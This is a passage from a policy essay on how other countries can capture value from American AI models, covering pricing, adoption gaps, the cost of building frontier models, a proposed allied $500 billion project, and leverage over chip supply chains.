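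About three-quarters of the world economy and about five-sixths of world manufacturing are outside the United States. If AI is worth most where the factories, skilled people, suppliers and trusted brands are, most of its value should arise in other countries. Competition should keep developers from capturing most of that value, since several companies sell similar models and can undercut one another.

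History gives reason to hope that much of the gain would reach other countries. In *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004), William Nordhaus estimated that innovators kept only about 2.2% of the value their innovations created between 1948 and 2001. The rest went mostly to consumers through lower prices. But that average includes many inventions that rivals could copy once they saw them, and a closed AI model is harder to copy than those were.

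Leicht and Ball (2026) argue in *The Race Worth Winning* that middle powers can compete, and even lead, in adapting frontier AI to their governments and economies. On this view, countries should focus more on using models than on making them.

The argument is weaker for countries that sell work AI can do. The Philippines earned about $38 billion in 2024 from call centres and other outsourced office work, roughly 8% of its national income. If foreign clients replaced a fifth of that work with AI, the country would lose about 1.6% of its income, and the savings would go to those clients. The Philippines would gain overall only if its own businesses gained more than that from using AI.

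### Splitting 100 units

Suppose an American AI model creates 100 units of value a year for customers in Indonesia, before they pay for it. The supplier can charge at most the difference between that value and what customers would get from the next best model. If a free Chinese model would create 75 units and cost 5 to run, customers would get 70 from it, so the American supplier could charge at most 30.

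If a model is worth 100 units to customers, two suppliers with equally good models can undercut each other until the price barely covers their costs, perhaps 10 units. A single supplier could charge 60 if the customers' best alternative would leave them with only 40.

Indonesia could also tax the supplier's local sales. The 3% rate in the table is realistic, since Kenya introduced a tax in December 2024 that works out at 3% of a foreign digital company's Kenyan sales. The 20% rate is much higher than is usual for such taxes.

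| Supplier's share | Indonesia keeps, no tax | With a 3% tax | With a 20% tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90 | 90.3 | 92 |
| 30 | 70 | 70.9 | 76 |
| 60 | 40 | 41.8 | 52 |

Indonesia would gain 30 units if a second good supplier cut the share from 60 to 30, while even the 20% tax recovers only 12. The tax columns also assume that the supplier absorbs the tax. If it raises its prices instead, Indonesian customers pay the tax, and the money only moves from them to their own treasury.

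Washington may object as well. Canada dropped its 3% digital services tax in June 2025 after President Trump broke off trade talks over it.

Indonesia's own businesses pay tax too. If the total gain is 100 units and the government taxes what stays in the country at 20%, it would collect 18 units when the supplier takes 10, but only 8 when the supplier takes 60. A high supplier share therefore hurts public budgets as well as customers, possibly just when displaced workers need help.

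### What foreigners pay now

So far, the sums leaving other countries are small. Anthropic earned about a third of its 2025 revenue outside the United States, according to 东方财富网's *Anthropic IPO文件显示 Anthropic 2025年约三分之一营收来自美国以外市场* (2026). Its total revenue was nearly $4.6 billion, so foreign customers paid about $1.5 billion, or less than 0.002% of the income of the world outside the United States. Its revenue has since grown very fast, reaching $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. If a third of that came from abroad, foreign customers were paying at an annual rate of about $22 billion.

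These low payments are partly good news. Most consumer use of Claude is outside the United States, and many of those users presumably pay nothing. OpenAI also offers a free tier, supported by advertising. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) reports that ChatGPT has more than a billion weekly users and earns advertising revenue at an annual rate of $1 billion, or about a dollar per user per year. A student in Nairobi who learns algebra from the free version benefits by much more than that.

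But the figures also make it doubtful that most of the value already arises abroad. Americans produce about a quarter of the world's income and provided two-thirds of Anthropic's revenue. Even leaving out China, where Anthropic does not sell, Americans spent more than four times as much on its products per dollar of income as everyone else. Most of that money comes from businesses, since subscriptions bring in less than a fifth. American companies therefore seem to be adopting AI faster than foreign ones, although Anthropic's rivals may have a different mix of customers.

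Today's prices could also be misleadingly low. Anthropic made an operating loss of more than $8 billion in 2025, according to 龙's *Anthropic 2万亿美元IPO自揭软肋*. Customers covered little more than a third of its costs, including research, and investors paid for the rest. By the third quarter of 2026 it had an adjusted operating margin of 11%, so it may not need to raise prices much to stay in business.

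Most of a customer's payment does not become the developer's profit. Some of it pays for Taiwanese chips and Korean memory, so Taiwan and South Korea can earn money when customers in Indonesia, for example, buy AI services.

### Falling prices

The price of a given AI ability matters most to a poor country, and it has fallen very fast. Epoch AI found that the price of matching GPT-4 on a set of PhD-level science questions fell 40-fold per year. Across the abilities it examined, the fall ranged from nine-fold to 900-fold per year. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) also found rapid declines in a larger dataset, but it cites earlier work in which the cost of solving problems from one hard maths competition fell only about three-fold per year.

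If prices fall by 90% a year, a service that costs a Kenyan clinic $5,000 this year will cost $500 next year and $50 the year after, so the clinic could reasonably wait.

A buyer who always wants a current model saves much less. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) estimates that prices halve every 1.10 years for the cheapest class of models and every 1.55 years for mid-range models. The models in each class also improve over time.

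Competition speeds up the fall in prices. The three largest American developers all moved to lower prices within weeks of one another in summer 2026, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Stop Competing on Smarts and Start Competing on Price*. OpenAI cut the price of its cheapest model, GPT-5.6 Luna, by 80%, but the price of the mid-range GPT-5.6 Terra by only 20%.

New AI abilities tend to be expensive at first because hard tasks take a lot of inference. An essay published by Epoch AI argues that these high prices don't last, because the price of any given level of ability falls so quickly. Poor countries may therefore get almost all of these abilities cheaply, but later than rich ones.

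### Who uses AI?

Microsoft estimates how many people aged 15 to 64 use generative AI in each country. It uses anonymous data on its own products, adjusted for differences in devices, internet access and population. The figures below come from Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) and, for the second quarter of 2026, from IT之家's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026). The Global North is roughly the richer countries and the Global South the poorer ones.

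| Period | Global North | Global South | Gap in percentage points | North divided by South |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | 22.9% | 13.1% | 9.8 | 1.75 |
| Second half of 2025 | 24.7% | 14.1% | 10.6 | 1.75 |
| First quarter of 2026 | 27.5% | 15.4% | 12.1 | 1.79 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 28.8% | 16.2% | 12.6 | 1.78 |

The gap between North and South is widening in percentage points, which Microsoft emphasises, but it has hardly changed in relative terms. The number of users per person grew by 26% in the North and 24% in the South over the whole period, so use in poorer countries is growing almost as fast, from a much lower base.

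The United States hosts the leading AI developers but ranked only 21st in the share of people using AI in the second quarter, at 33.0%, behind countries such as Ireland, France and Norway. The United Arab Emirates led with 73.3%, followed by Singapore with 64.3%, according to a September 2026 report by the Thai news agency InfoQuest. This fits the hopeful argument that the gains would reach other countries, but in these figures a person who asks a chatbot one question counts as much as a programmer who runs AI agents all day. Anthropic's revenue suggests that Americans account for more of the intensive, paid use.

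Japan shows how users can benefit from progress in foreign AI models that their country did not have to train. Early models answered about half the questions on Japanese professional exams correctly, and recent ones over 90%. The share of Japanese adults using AI rose by a third in about a year, and Japanese programmers uploaded 129% more code changes to GitHub than a year earlier, compared with 78% more worldwide. Microsoft thinks the models' improved Japanese contributed to these increases, though the timing alone cannot prove it.

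Speakers of smaller languages stand to gain less. Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report* finds that, even after adjusting for income and internet access, AI use is lower in countries such as Malawi and Laos, where people mostly speak languages with little digital text. It also estimates that nearly four billion people lack the basics for using AI, such as electricity, an internet connection and digital skills.

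In the first quarter of 2026, about 90% of people in the Global North were online, compared with 66% in the Global South. Among people with internet access, about 31% used AI in the North and 23% in the South. By this rough calculation, differences in internet access account for about half of the relative gap in AI use, and neither the US government nor Anthropic controls mobile coverage in countries such as Malawi.

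In *The Global Impact of AI* (2025), an International Monetary Fund working paper, Cerutti and colleagues estimated that AI could raise growth in rich countries by more than twice as much as in low-income ones. Rich countries have more office jobs that AI can assist, better infrastructure and easier access to the technology. The paper found that better preparation in poor countries would narrow the gap but probably not close it.

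The United Nations Development Programme warned of the same danger in *The Next Great Divergence* (2025), whose title refers to the period after 1800 when industrialising countries pulled away from the rest. The *Technology and Innovation Report 2025* from UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, found that corporate research and development is concentrated, with 100 companies, mostly American and Chinese, carrying out 40% of the world's total. All these forecasts date from 2025, before most of the progress described in earlier sections, and assume that AI changes economies fairly gradually.

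### What if the lead compounds?

Leicht is much less hopeful. A week after the June order against Anthropic, he told the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, that most countries without frontier models will by default bear the risks of AI and miss most of its benefits. His argument is about how a small lead could grow:

1. A frontier developer uses its best model to build the next one, and spends its revenue on more compute.
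2. Followers catch up partly by studying the leader's released models and distilling them.
3. Developers and governments increasingly keep the best models from foreigners, so followers have less to study.
4. Companies with early access improve their products sooner, learn from how those products perform, and feed the results back into the next round.

He therefore expects the lag of open models, which he put at about four months, to grow.

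Anthropic's plans support the first step of this argument. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets the company's stock market filing to mean that its core business plan is to "close the loop", or have AI improve AI, and that rivals will beat it if it doesn't. But if OpenAI and Google close the loop at about the same time, customers may still have three suppliers competing on price. American companies could then extend their lead over foreign ones while competition still limited what each could charge.

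Leicht accepts that a few months' lead may matter little while it takes 24 months to get a new product off the production line. If a Californian company's model finds a better material four months before a Stuttgart company's model does, that gap is short compared with the time needed to build the factory. He worries that automated factories will shorten the time production takes. The Californian company could also patent the material before the Stuttgart company finds it.

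The same delay leaves a follower further behind in output when growth is faster. Suppose two economies follow the same path, with the follower half a year behind, and both grow at a continuous rate *g*. The leader's output is then e^(0.5*g*) times the follower's. At a rate of 3%, close to the world's present growth, the leader's output is 1.5% higher. At 30% it is 16% higher, and at 100%, when output multiplies by 2.7 every year, it is 65% higher.

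| Growth rate | Leader's advantage, 2-month lag | 6-month lag | 24-month lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 0.5% | 1.5% | 6% |
| 30% | 5% | 16% | 82% |
| 100% | 18% | 65% | 639% |

While the lag stays the same, the percentage gap in output does too, because the follower grows as fast as the leader. Compounding in Leicht's sense means that the lag grows, moving to the right in the table, as a two-month head start for Americans becomes six months and then two years. At ordinary growth rates, even a two-year lag would lower a country's output by only about as much as a bad recession, but at 30% growth the leader's output would be almost twice the follower's.

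The formula probably overstates the cost of lagging models, because it assumes that a country's whole economy falls behind by as much as its AI does. According to WiredGov's *Middle Powers Must Win the AI Deployment Race* (2026), a model near the frontier is enough for most uses, including manufacturing, health care and shipping. Leicht sees a decent chance that some important uses will need the best model, and thinks a responsible middle power should not give up access to it. That seems right for direct competition, such as cybersecurity or a race for a patent, so a Japanese drug company has more to lose from a two-month wait than a Japanese hospital does.

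Slow adoption of AI could hurt poorer countries much more than a delay in getting the latest model. At its recent pace, the Global South would need four to five years to reach the North's present share of users. If its output lagged by the same amount of time, that lag alone would put the North about 14% ahead with annual growth of 3%, and make it nearly four times as productive with growth of 30%. The share of users is only a rough measure of economic benefit, but Nepal would clearly gain more from reliable electricity and good Nepali-language models than from a promise of same-day access to Mythos.

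### Would a Chinese lead or open weights share more?

Chinese developers have kept prices low and published the weights of many of their best models. They would have less reason to do either if they led by a wide margin, because companies give models away partly to win customers from a stronger rival.

China also has many of the complementary inputs. It accounts for nearly 30% of the world's manufacturing, compared with about 17% for the United States. Brookings describes it as already formidable in robotics and industrial automation, the field where many middle powers hope to earn their share of the gains. An American developer with a better battery design might need a Korean or German manufacturer, while a Chinese developer could more easily find one in Shenzhen.

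Germany, Japan and South Korea would therefore probably earn less under a Chinese lead, even if the models were cheaper. Kenya and Nepal import most of their machines and could gain if Chinese factories made those machines even cheaper. India is in between because it imports a lot of Chinese equipment but wants to build up its own industry.

Anyone buying AI should be better off under parity than under a lead by either country, since two rival countries would find it harder than one to keep prices high. An allied developer would keep some profits in the countries that funded it, but its effect on prices would depend on whether its models were good enough to make American companies charge less.

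Open weights reduce the supplier's share the most, because anyone with suitable machines can offer the same model. The remaining costs are chips, electricity and skilled staff, so much of the money would still go to Nvidia and cloud companies. Countries with engineers who can adapt a model to local work, such as India, would benefit most, but others would still gain from lower prices.

The United States has reason to resist an arrangement in which everyone gets frontier models for free a few months late. In the interview with 80,000 Hours, Leicht points out that if open models were only four months behind, American companies would have four months to sell each new model before a free one undercut it. They would then have less money for the next model. Other countries might accept slower progress in return for a larger share of the gains, but investors in the American companies would not.

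### Richer but weaker

A country can gain a lot from AI and still lose power relative to the United States. Suppose a European ally's income doubles over ten years while American income grows tenfold. The ally's people can afford better health care, better homes and longer holidays, but the size of its economy relative to America's has fallen to a fifth of what it was. If each country keeps spending the same share of its income on defence, the ally's defence budget falls by the same proportion relative to America's.

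Hirschman's argument about trade suggests that the ally would depend much more on the American market, and the United States much less on the ally's, so the ally would find a tariff threat like the one over Greenland harder to resist. Leicht doubts that European countries in this position would still be sovereign in any useful sense, but hopes they can keep some influence through the industrial bottlenecks they control.

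How much an American lead matters to a country depends partly on whom that country compares itself with. Poland fears Russia far more than it fears the United States. If American AI doubled Poland's income and Russia's stayed the same, Poland would be safer, however far ahead the United States was. Japan would gain less security from the same growth, because it would compare itself with China, which has good AI of its own.

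India wants to be a great power and would probably mind ranking permanently behind the United States and China, even if its people became much richer. Nepal's economy is already roughly one seven-hundredth the size of the American one, so losing more relative power would change little in its dealings with the United States, but doubling incomes would change most people's lives.

Relative wealth can still affect people in poor countries directly, because countries compete for things that remain scarce. If rich countries used their gains to hire more foreign nurses, a Nepali hospital could have an excellent AI model but too few staff to act on its advice.

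Microsoft estimates that even in Iran, the share of people using AI rose by 31% between the first half of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026. Iranian shops and students may well be gaining from AI, but their government would lose more from a stronger American military than it could collect in taxes on those gains.

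## Could other countries build a frontier model of their own?

A country could try to train its own frontier model to avoid depending on the United States or China. Only those two countries have trained one so far, and Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that no other country is credibly on a path to doing so. The basic methods are widely known, but paying to use them year after year is much harder than learning them.

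### What does a frontier model cost?

Most of the attention goes to the cost of the final training run. In 2024, Cottier, Rahman and colleagues estimated this cost for up to 45 models by working out how much of the hardware's useful life each run had used up and adding the electricity. They found that it had grown 2.4-fold a year for frontier models since 2016. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated on 5 November 2026, puts the growth at 3.5-fold a year. That is consistent with its other estimates that the computing used in a leading run grows fivefold a year and the amount of computing a dollar buys grows about 1.5-fold.

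The cost of the most expensive run to date has risen more slowly. Poleg's *Old/New* charts Epoch AI's estimates up to July 2026 and finds a roughly tenfold rise since GPT-4 in 2023, or about a doubling each year. At 3.5-fold a year, the cost would have risen about 65-fold. Epoch AI has estimates for only some models, so the chart may be missing the most expensive runs.

Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025), in *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, projected costs to 2028, in billions of dollars:

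| | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading training run | 0.5 | 1.1 | 2.8 | 6.6 |
| Leading cluster of chips | 3.0 | 5.7 | 10.8 | 20.6 |

The second row already looks far too low. Colossus 2, in Memphis, has about 550,000 chips. Woodward and Rogoyski put the price of 100,000 chips at $3 billion to $5 billion. At that rate, Colossus 2 would have cost $17 billion to $28 billion, about what the projection gives for 2028.

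Hardware makes up roughly half to two-thirds of the cost of developing a model, and research staff a quarter to a half. Electricity makes up only a few percent, but getting enough of it in one place is difficult. The record power capacity of a single data centre has doubled every 10 months, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*, and a gigawatt site takes about two years to build. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) estimates that a one-year delay would cost a 100-megawatt American data centre more than $500 million over its life, and concludes that getting connected quickly matters more than cheap energy or tax breaks.

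A developer then has to do it all again, because a new model stays at the frontier for only a few months. American developers can pay for the next model partly from sales, and investors are still willing to cover the rest. An August 2026 case study of Anthropic in Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* found that financing was unlikely to be the first limit on the company's growth in computing. Other countries therefore can't count on the leading developers running out of money soon.

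Matching last year's frontier model costs much less than building a new one. Better methods halve the computing needed for a given level of ability about every eight months, and chips also get cheaper. Together, these trends cut the cost about fourfold a year, so a training run that cost $1 billion in 2025 would cost roughly $240 million in 2026. A country such as South Korea could afford that, but its model would be a year behind the frontier.

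### An allied project for $500 billion

*The Moonshot* (Leicht, 2026), written days after the June order against Anthropic, gives the most detailed public estimate of what it would take to reach the frontier. Leicht sees the European Union, Canada and Australia as the likely founders of a joint project. He would welcome Britain, Japan and South Korea but doubts they would reliably join, because they depend on the United States for their security.

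The governments would own a company that works much like an American AI developer, with a few powerful founders and offices in several countries. Each government would appoint a senior "czar" to deal with the company, so that ministers didn't interfere with research. Members who left early would lose the money they had put in. The costs over four years add up as follows:

| Item | Billions of dollars |
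|---|---|
| About 3 million advanced chips, and data centres for them | 275–300 |
| Payments to win public support, such as electricity subsidies | 80 |
| Staff | 65 |
| Rented computing and public supercomputers, until the new sites open | 25 |
| Buying existing companies, such as Mistral and Cohere | 25 |
| Electricity and grid improvements | 13 |
| American coding models | 3 |
| Total | 486–511 |

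Leicht says he isn't an expert on chips and that his numbers could be off by a lot. His cost estimate can be checked against Woodward and Rogoyski's price of almost $40 billion per gigawatt. At that price, the data centres, which would draw 5 to 6 gigawatts, would cost $200 billion to $240 billion. Leicht's higher figure allows for a buyer with little experience in a crowded market, which seems reasonable.

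The electricity budget is probably too low. He allows $3 billion, but running 5.5 gigawatts at $80 per megawatt-hour costs about $3.9 billion a year. The staff budget may be too high. He sets aside $10 billion for 150 senior researchers at $5 million to $8 million a year each, but their pay would total less than $5 billion over four years. These errors are small compared with the total budget.

The number of chips matters much more. Three million of them would provide about 7.5 million H100-equivalents, more than four times what OpenAI had at the end of 2025. But if OpenAI's computing grows 2.5-fold a year, the current growth rate for the total power of new AI chips, the half it uses for research and training would pass 7.5 million H100-equivalents in 2028, before the allied project had installed all its chips. The project might therefore need far more than $500 billion to keep up. OpenAI's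 growth could slow, however. Epoch AI points out that the leading developers may soon use so much of the world's computing that they can't grow much faster than chip production.

He also expects the price to rise by about $100 billion for every six months of delay, to about $600 billion by December 2026. This fits Epoch AI's trends, which imply that spending on new AI chips is growing about 1.7-fold a year. At that rate, the chips and data centres would cost $190 billion to $200 billion more after a year.

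Getting the chips could be as hard as paying for them. According to RAND's *Pooling Europe's compute*, Europe had about 123,000 H100-equivalents at the start of 2026 and will have around 3.2 million by 2030 if all its confirmed and likely projects go ahead. Even the 2030 total is less than half of what Leicht's project needs. RAND suggests training one model across data centres in several countries, which would let Europe pool its chips but wouldn't add any. Kaltheuner notes that chip production is already close to its limit, so each new gigawatt of data-centre capacity in Europe means one less elsewhere.

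The founding members could afford an average of $125 billion a year, which is about 0.5% of the combined income of the EU, Canada and Australia. By comparison, capital spending by Amazon, Alphabet (Google's parent company), Meta, Microsoft and Oracle will probably exceed $700 billion in 2026, according to Brookings. But European governments are not used to spending on this scale. Stanford HAI counted only about $3.7 billion in European public AI contracts from 2013 to 2024.

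Governments would probably have to keep paying after the four years, because open-weight models limit what any developer can charge. Silicon Continent's *Three theses on AI value capture* lists the price of a million word fragments of output as $1.15 for the Chinese model MiniMax M2.5 and $25 for Claude Opus 4.6. A newcomer with few customers would have to charge a price between those two, or rely on governments to make local companies buy its model.

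### How could Washington stop it?

The United States could block chip sales to the project. Nvidia designs nearly all the chips it would need, and Washington already has the legal authority to stop their export. Leicht thinks it would be strange for a government that restricted Fable to supply a foreign attempt to build an equivalent.

He hopes Nvidia, which wants more customers, would lobby for the project. If that failed, the members would threaten to withhold things the American industry needs, such as ASML's machines and, if South Korea and Japan had joined, memory chips. He calls this a "coercion shield".

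The shield has serious weaknesses. The members he considers most likely to join make very little advanced memory, so they would rely mainly on ASML. Chip factories can keep running for some time without new machines, while a ban on chip sales would halt the project's expansion almost at once. TSMC also uses ASML's machines to make the chips the project would buy. Still, the threat might work if Washington expected the project to fail anyway and saw little reason to risk a fight over it.

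The second lever is access to coding models. AI agents already write and run much of the code at American AI developers, and researchers without them would work far more slowly. Anthropic has limited the use of its most advanced models for developing rival ones. Leicht suggests that the project buy access from a competitor such as OpenAI, and perhaps run the agents on its own chips, until it has built a good coding model.

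Since he wrote, the Chinese open-weight models Kimi K3.1 Pro and GLM-5.3 have given the project another fallback, though its members might find it embarrassing to rely on China. Chips seem to be the stronger lever, because no comparable substitute is available in large numbers.

Washington could also retaliate in unrelated areas, such as by imposing tariffs or withholding intelligence, or it could offer one member of the coalition a better deal to leave. The blogger guywj therefore proposes in *The Future's Not Set* that the same countries first use their combined leverage to bargain for access to American models. If the coalition fell apart, they would find out before spending $500 billion. If it held together but the bargaining failed, the coalition could then build the model. This order seems sensible, though it would delay the project and so raise its cost.

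A project that included the United States would avoid both levers. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a US-led partnership of governments and companies. This could give allies a formal say in frontier development, but they would still rely on American goodwill for chips.

### How well do CERN and Airbus fit?

Abecassis and colleagues are more optimistic about cost. Their November 2025 memo, published through the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, has 29 authors, including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio. It proposes a partnership of "AI bridge powers", countries with good researchers, data and some computing power but too few resources to stay at the frontier alone. The memo doesn't name the members, but one of its authors is a former chief scientific adviser to the Indian government, so a non-aligned country might be among them.

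The partnership would have a few main research centres, so not every member would host one. Countries could contribute money, computers, data or staff, and would receive rights to the models, possibly in proportion to what they put in. Appointed leaders would make most decisions without waiting for every government to agree. The memo gives no total cost, but estimates that infrastructure would cost tens of billions of dollars. The plan relies on more than €20 billion that the EU has already committed.

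The partnership can be so much cheaper because it would bet on new methods instead of matching American spending. The proposal cites DeepSeek and Mistral, which came fairly close to the frontier with less money. Leicht considers such bets worth making but too uncertain to rely on, because a developer with more computing power and more researchers is more likely to find a new method first. He is probably right for a country that needs to reach the frontier. DeepSeek and Mistral are better evidence that a smaller developer can stay a short way behind the frontier than that it can reach it.

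The memo also reports that 87 of the 100 most-cited researchers in machine learning come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. The count includes people who left home decades ago and have no plans to return. The figure shows that other countries can train excellent researchers, but it is weak evidence of how many would move back for a government project.

CERN, the European physics laboratory, is the memo's model for sharing costs. Its members pay roughly in proportion to their national income, and have done so since 1954. But CERN's budget is well under $2 billion a year, and it publishes its results. It also has no commercial rival that would make a discovery worthless by making it six months earlier.

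Airbus is a closer comparison because it makes a product and had to catch up with American companies. European governments lent it money to develop aircraft and divided the factories among their countries. Its first airliner entered service in 1974, but it did not deliver more aircraft than Boeing until 2003. Airbus had time to catch up because an airliner can sell for decades, whereas an AI model can become outdated in months. The United States might also respond with tariffs, as it did in 2019, when it imposed them on $7.5 billion of European goods over Airbus subsidies.

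ITER, an international fusion reactor in France, is a warning about letting members contribute in kind. Its members agreed in 2006 to make many of the parts at home and ship them to the site, and research is not due to start until 2034. The memo accepts that an AI partnership would have to move much faster than any of these projects.

### What have national programmes achieved?

Governments have so far chosen smaller programmes. The table gives their position in mid-2026, mostly from Woodward and Rogoyski and CNAS.

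| Programme | Money and hardware | Results | Main dependence |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | Aims to raise €200 billion; plans four or five "gigafactories" with about 100,000 chips each | One supercomputer with 24,000 chips; no gigafactory running | Imported chips, expensive electricity |
| United Arab Emirates | About $148 billion invested at home and abroad since early 2024; 5-gigawatt campus planned | Falcon open-weight models | American chips and conditions |
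| Saudi Arabia | Over $100 billion planned; target of 2.2 gigawatts | Arabic-language models | American technology and rules |
| Japan | One of the two largest investors; another $4 billion for the chipmaker Rapidus | Some domestic models and computing | Global supply chains |
| South Korea | Amount undisclosed; up to 1,536 chips for one model | A.X K1, an open-weight model | Nvidia chips |
| India | 11 projects, more than any other country | Sarvam and Param2 models | Foreign capital and chips |

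Money and electricity aren't enough for a country to have its own frontier developer. Five gigafactories would together have about 500,000 chips, fewer than Colossus 2 has at one site. The Emirati campus would have about as much power as Leicht's project needs, but American companies would operate its data centres.

South Korea's A.X K1 is an impressive model for its budget. It was trained for about 73 days on some 10 trillion word fragments, using 33 billion of its 519 billion weights for each fragment. A common rule of thumb estimates training computation by multiplying the weights in use by the number of fragments and by six. That gives about 2 × 10^24 operations, one-fiftieth of California's threshold for a frontier model.

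In December 2025 Canada and Germany agreed on a digital alliance that covers AI. Their best-known AI developers are Cohere and Aleph Alpha, and Leicht would absorb both into his project. He values their staff but not their structures or reputations, because neither company has come close to the frontier.

Models that are far behind the frontier can still be useful. Switzerland trained its Apertus model from scratch, and the canton of Ticino adapted it to translate confidential documents. The adapted model did this better than Meta's Llama Scout, according to CNAS. India's models serve languages that foreign companies have neglected.

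Foreign companies, mostly American, remain involved in most of these programmes. About 70% of the infrastructure and model projects that CNAS tracked in April 2026 had a disclosed foreign partner. The share fell to 63% in the August update because about half of the new projects disclosed none. The drop may reflect growing independence, but a project without a foreign partner can still run entirely on Nvidia chips.

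American companies also sell governments products marketed as AI sovereignty. *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* (Meinhardt, Pava and colleagues, 2026) covers what Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, Amazon and OpenAI offer. Nvidia has helped set up "AI factories" (ready-made data centres) in 25 countries, and sovereign AI reportedly brings in about $30 billion, or 14% of Nvidia's revenue. OpenAI has 18 national partnerships, which adapt its models to local needs but don't let the country inspect or own them.

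Meinhardt and colleagues found that these products often change a country's dependence without ending it. The products keep data in the country and give local developers chips they could not get before. But software written for Nvidia's chips is expensive to move to another maker's, and a company can change its mind. In 2026 OpenAI shelved Stargate UK, a data-centre project that was important to Britain's plans for sovereign AI.

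Yew, Creasey and colleagues (*The Commodification of AI Sovereignty*, 2026) compare these deals with the concessions that gave foreign oil companies exclusive rights to land in the Middle East in the twentieth century. They admit the comparison is imperfect, because AI companies come to sell a resource, whereas the oil companies came to buy one. They recommend measuring how much technology a deal actually transfers. A government could ask whether its own engineers could run the data centre, or train the next model, if the foreign company left.

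### Is a model slightly behind the frontier worth building?

Leicht thinks countries should either aim for the frontier or not launch a joint project at all. If Washington withholds the best models, he argues, a second-best model won't protect anyone and will fall further behind. If it doesn't, importing American models is cheaper. Abecassis and colleagues disagree, arguing that even a partnership that fell short would leave its members with data centres, trained staff and more influence.

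The events of 2026 fell between Leicht's two cases. Washington cut off Fable for 18 days and delayed some other models by weeks or months. A European model six months behind would have been a good substitute during those interruptions. But Chinese open-weight models already offer that, so what an allied model would add is protection against Beijing ending its releases. That protection could justify a few billion dollars a year, though probably not $125 billion.

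Whether the full project is worth its price depends mostly on how valuable frontier AI becomes. Spending 0.5% of income a year for four years adds up to 2% of one year's income. In the earlier example, a year-long cutoff cost a country with good Chinese models to fall back on at most 0.9% of a year's income, so the members would need to expect more than two such cutoffs for the project to pay off. But if American models added 20% to income instead of 2%, and Chinese models could replace only a quarter of that benefit instead of three-quarters, a year-long cutoff would cost about 15% of income. A 13% chance of a cutoff would then justify the project, or a 27% chance if the project had only a 50% chance of success.

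### Would another frontier developer make the world safer?

A successful project would reduce its members' risk of cutoffs and coercion. They could keep working through an order like the one in June, and a threat to cut them off would put little pressure on them. They could also use their own model to check American ones for hidden flaws or loyalties. Even an unfinished project might lead Washington to offer better terms, though it might also provoke the retaliation it was meant to protect against.

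Another frontier developer would also add to the competition. In the race model described earlier, a fifth team raises the chance of disaster from 61% to 67% if enmity is at its maximum. A publicly owned developer could be more careful than the teams in the model, because it wouldn't need to win customers quickly. Abecassis and colleagues want it to make safety one of its main goals, partly to attract researchers. But governments that had spent $500 billion and were still behind would be under great pressure to catch up, and Mistral's last place in the Future of Life Institute's safety grades gives another reason for doubt.

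An allied project would also create another set of dangerous weights to guard. If each holder has the 2% yearly risk of a leak assumed earlier, adding a fifth developer raises the chance of at least one leak a year from about 8% to about 10%. The increase could be larger, since the project would have sites in several countries and would hire thousands of people quickly. The Future Society warns that American firms may not place their frontier weights in Europe unless security there improves, and the allied project would have to solve the same problem for its own weights.

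Treaty allies would get most of the protection but also bear most of the risk, because they have the most to lose if Washington withdraws military support. India could join as a partner or, under Leicht's plan, pay for guaranteed access without full voting rights. Nepal would remain a customer, but it would have another supplier, which might be less likely to cut it off. Abecassis and colleagues argue that members with different interests would find it hard to agree on withholding a model from everyone else. Iran would probably gain nothing directly, since the likely members have their own sanctions against it, but it would gain if someone stole the weights.

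## What can richer allies offer or withhold in return for access?

A country that cannot build a frontier model can still bargain for access to one. How much it gets depends on what each side would lose if the deal failed. In a simple version of this idea, published by the mathematician John Nash in 1950, each side gets what it would have had without a deal, plus half of the extra value the deal creates.

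Suppose a deal between Japan and an American supplier is worth 100 units to the two sides together. Without it, Japan would get 20 from open-weight models, and the supplier would earn 30 by selling its capacity elsewhere. The deal adds 50, and if they split that gain equally, Japan gets 45 and the supplier 55. If better alternatives raise Japan's fallback to 40, the deal adds only 30, but Japan's share rises to 55. Japan would also get 55 if it became harder to replace and the supplier's fallback fell from 30 to 10.

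Real negotiators rarely split anything equally, and the side that feels a loss first is under more pressure to give way. A customer can lose access to a model within hours, while a chipmaker may not feel the lack of a new machine for a year.

The United States would also lose if its allies stopped cooperating with it. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (2026) argues that China's protected home market and vast production capacity give it a scale that no Western country can match alone. On this view, the United States can keep its lead only by combining its demand and production with its allies'.

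### How long could the United States do without allied suppliers?

The strongest thing some allies can withhold is a part of the chip supply chain. The times below are rough estimates.

| Supply | When the United States would feel a halt | Time to replace most of it |
|---|---|---|
| Dutch lithography machines | A year or more for new machines, much sooner for repairs and spare parts | Ten years or more |
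| Korean memory | Weeks to months, as stocks run out | Two to four years |
| Japanese chipmaking materials | Weeks to months | One to three years, longer for the most advanced |

ASML shipped the first prototypes of its most advanced type of machine in 2006, but chipmakers did not use the technology for mass production until around 2019. An American competitor would know that the design works, and AI might speed up the engineering. But the competitor would still have to find or replace hundreds of specialised suppliers, such as Germany's Zeiss, which makes the mirrors.

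Memory is easier to replace because Micron, a US company, already makes about a fifth of the fast memory used with AI chips. Micron began building a memory factory in Idaho in 2023 and expected to start production in 2027. Japanese companies make about nine-tenths of the most advanced photoresists, the light-sensitive coatings that chipmakers use to print circuits. Other companies make similar chemicals, but a chipmaker may need to test a new one for a year or more before relying on it.

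Japan has already tried using such materials as leverage. In July 2019, during a dispute over wartime forced labour, it tightened controls on exports of three chipmaking chemicals to South Korea. Korean chip factories kept running, and South Korea quickly found other sources for much of one chemical, hydrogen fluoride. Japan ended the controls in 2023. The threat of a halt probably gave Japan more leverage before it acted, because its customers started looking for alternatives once it did.

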